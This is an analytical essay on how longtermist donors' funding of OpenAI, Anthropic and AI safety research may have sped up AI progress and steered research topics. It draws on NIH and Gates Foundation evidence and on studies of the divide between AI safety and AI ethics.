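1. Somebody will build transformative AI whether or not longtermists help.
2. The leading developers will have the most influence over how safely it happens, and much safety research needs access to their models.
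3. A developer that takes the danger seriously will behave better than the one that would otherwise have been in its place.
4. So helping such a developer to the front is worth some extra speed.

The phrase "in its place" is the argument's weak point, because Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google rather than replacing either of them. A careful laboratory that joins a race can make the others hurry, so Anthropic's founders may have behaved better than OpenAI's would have and still left everyone with less time to prepare. The argument works better for money that changes how an existing company behaves, which is what Open Philanthropy hoped to do at OpenAI, than for money that starts another company.

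Anthropic's defenders can say that it has changed its rivals' behaviour by example and was slow to race when it had the chance. By its own account, it had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and held it back. Its incentives look different now. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails, and it will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the whole industry to agree on anything further. This may be sensible, since if one company stops, another may just take the lead. But it means that donors who hoped their money would slow AI development have so far funded a well-intentioned competitor.

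Tallinn anticipated this problem and, before investing in 2021, asked Dario Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds. He wanted to take another investor's place, so that Anthropic would have a more safety-minded shareholder but no more money. If a fund would have invested the same amount on the same terms, he added nothing to Anthropic's budget. But that fund would still have had its money and might have put it into another AI company, so taking an investor's place limits the acceleration only if that investor's next-best choice is something other than AI.

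### What if the donors had kept their money?

Defenders of the OpenAI grant can say that OpenAI was already running and rich backers had promised it up to $1 billion. Without Open Philanthropy, it would probably have sought commercial money before 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The grant might even have delayed the commercial race slightly.

But most of the promised billion never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million may have been over a fifth of the total. Research also depends on luck. Suppose each experiment cost OpenAI $1 million and had a 1 percent chance of producing something that would excite investors. With $135 million, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^135, or about 74 percent. With $105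 million, it is about 65 percent. In that case the grant would have mattered, but only if OpenAI couldn't have raised the $30 million elsewhere, and with its reputation it probably could have.

Young companies routinely offer board seats to major early backers, so the seat OpenAI offered isn't strong evidence that it was desperate. Critics sometimes read it that way because a seat is a lot to give for $30 million.

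The case that the donors made a difference is stronger for Anthropic. Its first two rounds raised $704 million, which was nearly all the money the company had for two years. Tallinn's $60 million and FTX's $500 million made up about 80 percent of that, and Schmidt and others supplied some of the rest. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The first two rounds are only half a percent of that total, but this share understates their importance to the company in its early years.

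Venture capital firms also don't seem to have been eager to invest in Anthropic. Singh reports that none led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023, at the urging of one partner, and that several other firms preferred OpenAI. Iconiq, which led a $13 billion round in 2025, had earlier turned Anthropic down. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023, and Google promised up to $2 billion a month later. By then ChatGPT had shown investors how much money chatbots might make, so Amazon and Google might have been much harder to persuade in early 2022.

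Without the early money, Anthropic would most likely have been smaller and come later, perhaps by a year. Its founders had led important research at OpenAI, so somebody would have backed them, but hardly anyone else was offering $500 million before ChatGPT. This estimate is a judgment, and the effect on the whole field is even less certain. Suppose Anthropic's presence makes the field advance 10 percent faster. If the early money brought Anthropic forward by a year, advanced AI arrives about a month sooner (12 − 12 ÷ 1.1 = 1.1). If Anthropic would never have existed without it, and advanced AI comes nine years after the company's founding, the difference is almost ten months.

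Even a month matters on longtermist assumptions. Assuming, as before, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, and counting only people alive today, getting it a month sooner does more harm than good if the earlier arrival raises the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. A defender of the early investors would have to believe that a month's speedup raised the risk by less than that, or that Anthropic's safety work more than offset the increase.

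### Is delay a waste of lives?

Some longtermists might welcome the month. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom pointed out that if future people count as much as present ones, any delay in reaching the stars is an enormous loss. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and could support 10^10 biological humans per star, or 10^23 at a time. If a life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, each second of delay loses around 3 × 10^13 possible lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^14. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

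This sounds like a reason to go as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the settled future would last *T* years and be equally good in every year. A delay of *D* years loses the fraction *D* ÷ *T* of its value. Lowering the chance of extinction by Δp gains the fraction Δp of it. The two balance when

D = Δp × T

If the future lasts a billion years and the risk of extinction falls by one percentage point, the acceptable delay, D, is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or 10 million years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom could say that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The number of people who might live multiplies both sides of the formula, so it cancels out, and a donor can't justify speed by assuming a larger future population. By the same formula, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance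 of extinction by more than one in a billion.

That result depends on giving possible people full weight. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, matter. On that view speed matters far more, because people alive today may die before a technology that could have saved them arrives. This is a better argument for speed than any based on the number of stars people could settle. If advanced AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). A reasonable person could doubt that a pause would achieve so much.

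### Donors who want speed

Marc Andreessen puts the argument about present lives most bluntly, calling deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. The same manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes. He thinks a machine takeover is so unlikely that delaying AI would do harm and almost no good, so he rejects Bostrom's calculation rather than accepting it and weighing it differently. His conclusion does follow if the probability of a takeover is small enough.

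Bostrom's arithmetic can also be used to argue for speed, because the formula assumes that nothing dangerous happens while we wait. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over a century at about one in six, a figure Tallinn has repeated. Subtracting Ord's one in ten for AI leaves about one in 15 per century, or one in 1,500 per year, for other dangers such as engineered pandemics. If safe and powerful AI would end those dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if the extra preparation lowered the risk from AI by more than one in 1,500. That threshold is much stricter than one in a billion, and it doesn't depend on how long the future lasts.

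This still gives the accelerationist little support unless AI itself is fairly safe. If the risk from AI is one in ten, a year of preparation has to reduce it by only one part in 150, which seems a modest requirement. If the risk is one in 100,000, no amount of preparation can meet the threshold, and going faster is right. So Andreessen and Tallinn could agree on the value of the future and accept all of Bostrom's reasoning, but still want opposite policies because they disagree about the size of the risk. Some accelerationists also disagree about values. They think the growth of intelligence is good even if machines replace us, so they might not consider a takeover a catastrophe.

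The democratic objection applies to accelerationists at least as strongly as to longtermists. Nobody elected Andreessen, and investors who speed up a dangerous technology or slow down a useful one impose that choice on everyone without asking. The egalitarian objection also applies to both groups, since AI investors on either side get rich if the companies do. Accelerationists' beliefs conflict less with their investments, but those investments also give them an obvious reason to hold those beliefs. Moskovitz and Tuna at least tried to separate their beliefs from their investments by giving up their shares.

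Accelerationists have a better answer to the charge of paternalism. They seldom claim to be protecting humanity from its own bad choices, and many want companies to publish their models so that anyone can use and change them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was unsure about spreading AI widely, because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. Publishing a model lets more people use it, but doesn't change who has the money and the largest computers.

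The critics' complaint that longtermist money sped up AI is in tension with their complaint that it concentrated power. If the money sped AI up, it probably did so by adding a competitor, and more competitors mean less concentration among AI companies. On the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, two laboratories of equal size score 0.5 and three score 0.33. By that measure, Tallinn could say that he was spreading control over AI more widely when he backed Anthropic.

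## Does funding change what researchers study?

Funders rarely tell researchers what to study, but they influence it by choosing what to pay for. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) says that officials who want more research on a disease usually change the rewards for studying it and hope that scientists will follow. So longtermist money could steer AI research even if no grantmaker interfered with a grantee's work.

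### Steering without orders

Funders steer research most openly through calls for proposals. In 2003 Bill Gates announced $200 million for "grand challenges in global health". According to The Scientist, a panel of prominent scientists would first choose ten critical problems, such as developing mosquitoes that resist malaria, and research teams would then bid for grants of up to $20 million each to work on them.

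A funder can change a field by choosing among applicants, even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose five people who study how AI models work internally and five who study AI law apply for five grants. If the funder picks four model researchers and one legal researcher, 80 percent of the funded projects are about models, even though all five researchers are doing what they had already planned.

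Funders can also pay for entry into a field, through fellowships, courses and first jobs for people who haven't settled on a subject.

Applicants' guesses about what a funder wants are the hardest influence to observe. Suppose a researcher could propose a project on deceptive AI models or one on AI and wages. She thinks the wages project is twice as valuable, but that it has a 10 percent chance of being funded, while the deception project has a 30 percent chance. The deception project therefore has the higher expected value, so she proposes that one. Her guess about the funder may be wrong, but the funder won't find out, because it never receives the wages proposal.

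Recruiting newcomers can change a field's balance as much as persuading established researchers to switch topics, which is what critics who say that money steers research often picture. If 20 of a field's 100 researchers study AI takeover, persuading 20 of the others to switch raises the share to 40 percent. Recruiting 33 newcomers to study takeover has almost the same effect (53 ÷ 133). But switching takes 20 people away from other topics, while recruitment does so only if the newcomers would otherwise have studied those topics.

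### Targeted grants in American medicine

The best causal evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. Most of its grants pay for projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues requests for applications on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2–3 million for each request. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data on 453 of these requests from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research topics.

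Myers first looked at who applied, comparing each request with scientists' earlier publications. Scientists mostly pursued requests close to their existing work. Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but mattered far less than similarity. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

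He inferred from these choices how much extra funding researchers need to change direction. The abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a one-standard-deviation change, "a qualitatively small difference", at an extra $1 million a year. That is a fourfold increase, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract omits these figures but calls the switching costs large. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, puts the price of a 30 percent change at roughly $4 million, far more than NIH's common grants provide.

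He then estimated the effect of winning a grant. Winners and losers differ in many ways, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted funding changes what scientists study, but only temporarily and at a high cost. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost, so steering research doesn't have to make it worse.

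A grant's label can also suggest that the funder has more influence over research than it does. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* matched 337,573 publications to grants for four diseases. In most of the pairs, the grant was for one disease and the paper was on another.

Major events can quickly change what scientists study. During the covid-19 pandemic, respiratory infections doubled their share of the global disease burden, and their share of health research rose from 3 percent in 2019 to between 12 and 14 percent in 2020 and 2021, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025). Emergency funding surely helped, but many scientists would have wanted to work on the pandemic anyway. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have affected AI researchers similarly.

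### The Gates comparison

Like Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation spends a technology fortune according to a firm view of which problems matter most. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that more than 97 percent of the foundation's global health money went to infectious diseases and less than 3 percent to chronic ones. About half of its $9 billion in grants between 1998 and 2007 went to recipients in the United States.

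These figures show what the foundation wanted to fund, but not what its grantees would have studied otherwise. Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates its effect on researchers' topics. Matthews and Ho (2008), in *The grand impact of the Gates Foundation*, point out that public agencies fund much academic research and so often determine its direction. A private foundation might therefore steer research most by changing what those agencies fund. But if an agency and a foundation both start funding malaria research, the agency may be responding to the disease rather than to the foundation.

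Economists who study how funders influence each other need something that changes only one funder's budget. One approach uses the membership of the congressional committees that decide NIH's budget, since committee members can direct money to a disease for political reasons. Nothing similar seems to exist for the Gates Foundation, whose donors decide the budget themselves.

Critics and organisers of the foundation's Grand Challenges programme disagreed about who was in charge. In *Keep Philanthropic Funding Distinct*, Fitzpatrick objected to the foundation's close partnership with NIH. The organisers replied in The Scientist's *Foundations and Research Decisions* that the grants would be chosen by an independent board of 20 experts, only two or three of whom worked for NIH. An independent board is a good answer to concerns about favouritism, but it doesn't reduce the power of whoever chose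 the list of problems.

As a reason to welcome that power, Fitzpatrick also cites the fact that only a tenth of the roughly $70 billion spent on health research went to diseases that caused 90 percent of the world's disease burden. A donor who pushes research toward these neglected diseases is still steering it, but in a direction most egalitarians would like.

Some recipients depend on the Gates Foundation much more than others. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the foundation provided 9.5 percent of the World Health Organization's revenue from 2010 to 2023, and that the agency had to spend this money on projects the foundation defined. The epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim told Undark (2025) that people in South Africa see Gates money as a supplement to the country's basic research. He is one of the foundation's scientific advisers,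 so he isn't neutral, but a funder plausibly has less influence where researchers have other sources of funding.

Interviews reveal influence that financial records miss. *Private capital in a public field*, a study of global health policy in Germany, found that people in the field think foundations choose themes and bring people together as well as provide money. Some described the resulting network of funded organisations as a "self-sustaining industry". The interviews are evidence of how participants perceive this influence, but they don't show how many of them would have worked on something else without the funding.

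### Does this apply to AI safety?

Myers's cost estimates probably don't apply to research on language models. Medical scientists train for years in one speciality and build laboratories around it. Someone who studies language models can often move to another question about them using the same computers, so a similar change of direction should cost far less than $4 million.

Independent AI safety researchers also have fewer alternative sources of funding. A scientist who ignored an NIH request could still apply for an ordinary NIH grant. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supply at least three quarters of the private money for AI safety, so a researcher whose topic appeals to neither may have to join a company, find a university post or leave the field. Funders with such a large share can change what researchers study just by having narrow interests. But researchers who can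 get jobs at AI companies depend less on these donors.

His result about similarity should carry over better. If researchers mostly respond to funding calls that are close to their existing work, a call for research on AI takeover will mainly attract people who already worry about it. It matters less that the effect fades in such a young field. Some AI safety topics have not existed for much longer than four or five years, so a temporary push at the start could decide which ones get established.

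None of this evidence covers recruitment, because the NIH applicants were already scientists. Recruitment is probably where AI safety donors have had the most effect. The $4 million that it takes to shift one medical scientist by 30 percent could pay 40 newcomers $100,000 each for a year. In the July 2026 dataset, field-building (paying for the fellowships, courses, forums and organisations that bring people into a field) accounts for $326 million of itemised grants, more than any research topic. That total includes Britain's £100 million for what became its AI Security Institute, which fits the category poorly, but about $200 million remains without it.

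### Money and papers in AI safety

The compiler of the dataset also counted preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, and compared them with grants. The most striking result concerns interpretability, which is research on what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. The comparison uses this ratio:

gap = papers on the topic ÷ (grants for the topic × average papers per dollar)

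A topic with a gap of 1 has as many papers as you would expect from its grants. Interpretability has a gap of about 37, because the dataset contains only $1.04 million of itemised grants for it. The table compares interpretability with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and with AI safety research as a whole.

| Research | Itemised grants | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2025 | Growth |
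|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1.04M | 69 | 657 | 10-fold |
| RLHF | None | 25 | 1,777 | 71-fold |
| AI safety as a whole | $764M | 351 | 3,813 | 11-fold |

The paper counts come from keyword searches, so they miss work that uses other terms and include some that has little to do with safety. But the growth in RLHF papers is too large for these errors to explain, which shows that a topic can grow very fast without grants that mention it.

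The funding figures in the ratio are much too incomplete to show that donors ignored interpretability or had no influence on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly totals don't show which topics its grantees worked on. If just 2 percent of its $144 million paid for interpretability, the gap would fall from 37 to about 10. Another $84 million, including the $30 million grant to OpenAI, has no specific topic.

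General support grants cause a further problem because the recipient can change its research topic. The compiler associates Redwood Research with AI control, the name for its work on untrustworthy systems. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, but Redwood did not have a formal agenda for AI control until 2023. The donors may have trusted a group of people who later chose the topic themselves, but labelling these grants as AI control makes it look as though donors funded the topic before researchers took an interest in it.

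Records of health research have the same gap. *Priority gaps and promising areas in maternal health research* examined 2,292 publications from 2000 to 2012. Haemorrhage and hypertension were the two main causes of death among mothers, yet a high proportion of papers on them named no funder. The paper attributes this to researchers carrying on without adequate support. Some of them presumably had university salaries, which aren't recorded as grants for haemorrhage research.

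### What the companies paid for

In AI, company salaries are the largest missing expense. RLHF has no itemised grants because companies had good reason to pay for it themselves, since it became the standard way to make chatbots useful. Donors had some part in its early history, because Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI when researchers there helped to develop the method, but they were not responsible for much of the 71-fold rise after 2021.

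Companies also pay for much of the best-known work on interpretability. Anthropic has published on it since 2021, and in July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for looking inside its models. The number of interpretability preprints then rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025. Free tools make a topic easier for students and academics to study, so a company can influence what people work on even if it doesn't pay them. The compiler's remark that interpretability depends almost entirely on a single funder is wrong if this work is counted.

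The gap depends on counting grants but not venture capital. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million, nearly 50 times all the itemised grants for the topic. Including that and the other $218 million that investors put into AI safety and security start-ups lowers the gap from 37 to about 1. This overcorrects, because start-ups also spend money on products and sales, and a recent investment can't explain earlier papers. But since the gap disappears when we include venture capital, we can learn little about donors from it.

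Companies could also have worse motives than donors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies sought out research that blamed the effects of smoking on other causes. Scientists who dropped the link to tobacco seemed less threatening, which made them easier to fund. Two of the companies also worked with politicians to keep public money from a scientist who criticized the industry.

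An AI company can draw researchers away from the question of whether to build its models without suppressing that question. It can hire people to make the models more obedient and leave the question to others. The result would look very similar to donors steering research toward technical problems, and the two are hard to separate because donors and companies often want the same work.

Some effective altruists worry that the two influences will merge when Anthropic's employees start to give away their shares. If they are right, the budgets of groups that recommend binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly over the next few years than those of groups whose research helps companies police themselves. But the employees might not all give to the same causes, and some may well fund Anthropic's critics.

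Better records would help, but they would not always show how each funder affected the research. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used the acknowledgements in papers to study who funds research on CRISPR, a method of editing genes. It found that philanthropists concentrated on particular developments while government agencies spread their money more widely. But many projects had several funders, and the acknowledgements couldn't show what each one had changed. The same would be true of an interpretability paper by a student with a Coefficient grant, a supervisor on a university salary and a co-author at Anthropic.

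### Did governance follow the donors?

The case that funding steers research looks stronger in AI governance, the study of laws and institutions for AI. Grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Nearly all of the rise to $10.3 million came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although the compiler of these figures describes the growth as an explosion after ChatGPT.

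These figures also leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that grant adds $11 million a year and raises the 2020 total from $1.5 million to $12.5 million. Donors were therefore funding governance research on a large scale about three years before most politicians took an interest in it.

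Governance has produced few preprints relative to its grants. The money may have bought little research, but governance researchers often write reports and briefings that a search of preprints would miss. Governance is the best candidate for a topic that donors helped to create, because they funded it early. But they may only have foreseen a demand that ChatGPT would have produced anyway, in which case their grants brought the research forward by a few years.

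### The decline of agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. Its proponents hoped it would show how to build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to it in 2013, then moved away from technical research toward communications and policy in 2024. The compiler suggests that donors stopped finding abstract theory convincing once large language models came to dominate the field.

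That may be true, but in the dataset agent foundations received more grant money than its number of papers would predict, so it was not obviously short of funding. Researchers also had their own reason to lose interest, since language models gave them real systems to experiment on. If those models changed the minds of both donors and researchers, grants and research would fall together even if neither influenced the other.

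The decline also looks steeper than it was because other topics grew. Foundational and strategic work, which includes agent foundations, fell from 67 percent of the recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. The number of these events fell from about six to about five, while the total across all topics rose from nine to 82.

Its ideas also lasted longer than its funding. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research, yet researchers and policymakers still use concepts they emphasised, such as alignment. Most of this happened before large donors arrived. A few persuasive writers can set a research agenda with very little money, though donors may later decide how many people work on it.

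### FTX as a natural experiment

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed one funder of AI safety research for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Economists value such events because they work almost like experiments, but nobody seems to have published a study that uses this one to measure how funding affects what AI safety researchers work on.

Comparing the whole field before and after FTX collapsed wouldn't isolate the effect of losing its funding. The number of AI safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, but ChatGPT came out the same month FTX failed. Other donors also replaced some of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving by $24 million from 2022 to 2023, more than the $18.7 million of named AI safety grants from FTX's Future Fund.

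A better study would compare two groups of researchers to whom the Future Fund had promised money. One group had received it before the collapse, and the other was still waiting. The study would measure how much of each group's work was on the promised topic, before and after November 2022:

effect = (change among those still waiting) − (change among those already paid)

Suppose the share falls from 60 to 40 percent among people who were still waiting, and from 60 to 55 percent among those with the money. The loss of funding then accounts for 15 percentage points of the first group's fall. If ChatGPT affected both groups equally, subtracting one change from the other removes its influence. Researchers could measure topics as Myers did, by comparing the text of each person's later papers with their original proposal. They should also record who left the field, since money may keep people in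 AI safety without changing which problem they study.

The main difficulty is sample size. Redwood alone received $6.6 million from FTX, over a third of the named total, and it had other funders. If each group had 30 researchers, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 40 points, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 29 points or more. With 200 researchers in each group, it could detect effects of about 11 points. People who had already received money may also have faced demands to return it, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

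Someone who has spent six months learning a topic may also continue with it unpaid after losing a grant, even if they would never have started without the promise of money. So if the study found no effect, that would show that researchers persist with topics they have already started, but not that donors have no influence over which topics they take up.

### What Coefficient could test

Coefficient's calls for proposals would allow a more direct test. In 2025 it announced one such call, with $40 million for technical AI safety research. No published evaluation seems to show whether the call changed what applicants study.

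Coefficient knows who applied, what they proposed and who narrowly missed out. An independent economist could compare those who narrowly missed out with those who narrowly won funding, as Myers did with NIH scientists, and follow both groups' papers for five years. The comparison would be better if Coefficient drew lots among proposals of similar quality, because only chance would determine which ones were funded.

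Comparing winners with losers would miss the effect on researchers who changed their plans in order to apply, since both groups would include them. To detect that effect, the economist would have to include people who never applied, and check whether researchers close to the call's topics moved toward them after the announcement more than researchers further away did. The call might have changed the work of people who received no funding.

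## Does the funded field exclude other research and other people?

Critics say that the AI safety field excludes people because of the harms they study, the country they live in or the people they have criticised, and that the field's donors are partly to blame. Some people may never apply for a grant because they think the field has no place for them, though others may prefer different work.

### A community with its own way of knowing

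Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, roughly how a community comes to count something as knowledge. They analysed four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, according to an abstract from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, and that these activities reinforce each other.

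They illustrate this with an imaginary student. She worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. Discussions there persuade her to make a career of reducing the risks, so she joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. The example also extends to the other activities. If she believes a forecast that AGI is close, the work will seem urgent to her, and a prize lets a sponsor choose a problem and get strangers to work on it.

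The study describes the AI safety community in depth but deliberately leaves out AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety is the more closed of the two. It also can't show whether the community shapes its members' views or attracts people who already hold them. If the student feared an AI takeover before she found the forums, she found company there, but the forums didn't form her views. Testing this would require interviewing students before they joined and again two years later, along with similar students who never joined. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and her colleagues for the claim that the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking, but a description of a community's habits can't establish that causal claim.

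According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on its sister site, LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. These researchers are mostly keeping themselves out of those venues, but this also gives outsiders fewer chances to check their work.

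The isolation also has an older cause. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and federal agencies still have little interest in funding it. So researchers turned to donors who took the subject seriously. To that extent, the donors kept the field going, and it would have been isolated even without them.

### 83 percent of which collaborations?

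Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They gave each paper a score:

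score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

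Their headline result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. It is odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the numbers fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there are then about 277 between two safety authors (73.5 ÷ 26.5 × 100) and 214 between two ethics authors (68.2 ÷ 31.8 × 100), and

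(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors. The 83 percent figure covers only people who stick to one side, so it doesn't show that four out of five collaborations in the two fields stay within a group. Those people do prefer to work with their own group. If they chose co-authors at random, only about half of their collaborations would stay within it.

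*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the split a false binary, and the large number of mixed authors seems to support this. But the keywords probably exaggerate the mixing. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper about testing a hiring algorithm for racial bias could count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the two communities are connected mainly through a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that 58 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people. But any network with a few very prolific authors will have hubs like this. To test whether that explained the result, they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors and measured again.

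| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the dependence on hubs is therefore unrelated to the divide. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile, partly because the top 1 percent's share of the chains falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But removing those authors also reduces the share to zero when the labels are shuffled. The last row is better evidence of separation, although the gap is modest. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors are within five links of each other, so by this measure ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

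### Funding, topic or training?

The network study contains no data on grants. Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, along with separate conferences and departments, but they don't test this. Differences in topic and training are the more obvious explanations, because people rarely write a paper together unless they share a problem and a method.

AI ethics and AI safety research differ a great deal in their topics and methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Words like "injustice" and "facial recognition" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and terms for technical faults and hidden "backdoors" in models almost only in the safety papers. Ethics researchers often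 involve the people a system affects in their research, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Someone who interviews crowdworkers and someone who traces circuits inside a neural network would have little reason to write papers together, even if the same foundation funded them both.

Topic and training probably explain most of the gap in co-authorship. Funding may still influence both, because donors who spend heavily on fellowships help decide what newcomers learn. To separate these causes, a study could compare pairs of researchers with the same topic and similar training, and check whether those with a common funder write together more often. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding among the questions they leave open.

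They did find that the abstracts of the two fields have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics papers. Both fields now study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and ways to explain what a model is doing. If longtermist money were driving the fields apart, we would expect their abstracts to become less similar as the funding grew. But large language models gave both fields the same systems to study, which could hide any such effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers who write with AI tools may be starting to sound alike.

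Money can also draw outsiders in. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote about why academics in their field were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's workings. They joked that students needed advisers and that "[f]unders need grant recipients."

### How broad is AI safety?

The best evidence against the charge of narrowness is *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), in which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh review 383 papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and sorted the papers they found into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that tampers with its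 own reward, and included the few papers that discuss extinction directly. They conclude that AI safety covers far more than existential risk and resembles the safety engineering of aircraft or power stations.

This is a fair description of the papers they found, but many of those papers may have little to do with longtermist donors. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" alongside machine learning terms, which turned up a lot of ordinary engineering. They left out the forums and most preprints, where researchers worried about an AI takeover tend to publish. A critic who says that donors fund a narrow set of topics and a reviewer who says that AI safety is broad could both be right, because they are talking about different groups of researchers.

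In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that many still talk as if safety meant only catastrophes from future systems, or only a kind of engineering. Work on bias, privacy or the private concentration of power ends up at the margins, although it fits the definition. They argue that the field's boundaries matter because they affect who works with whom, which projects funders consider and whom politicians treat as experts.

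This definition lets more projects compete for funding but doesn't rank them, so a longtermist could adopt it and still give every dollar to work on AI takeover. It would also make the field look less concentrated, because Humanity AI, the $500 million foundation coalition, would count as a funder of AI safety. Adding its money to the about $552 million of private grants in the fullest count so far would cut Coefficient's share from 55 to 29 percent. The grants themselves would not change, so a researcher who wants to study AI takeover would depend on Coefficient as much as before.

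### Do critics face pressure?

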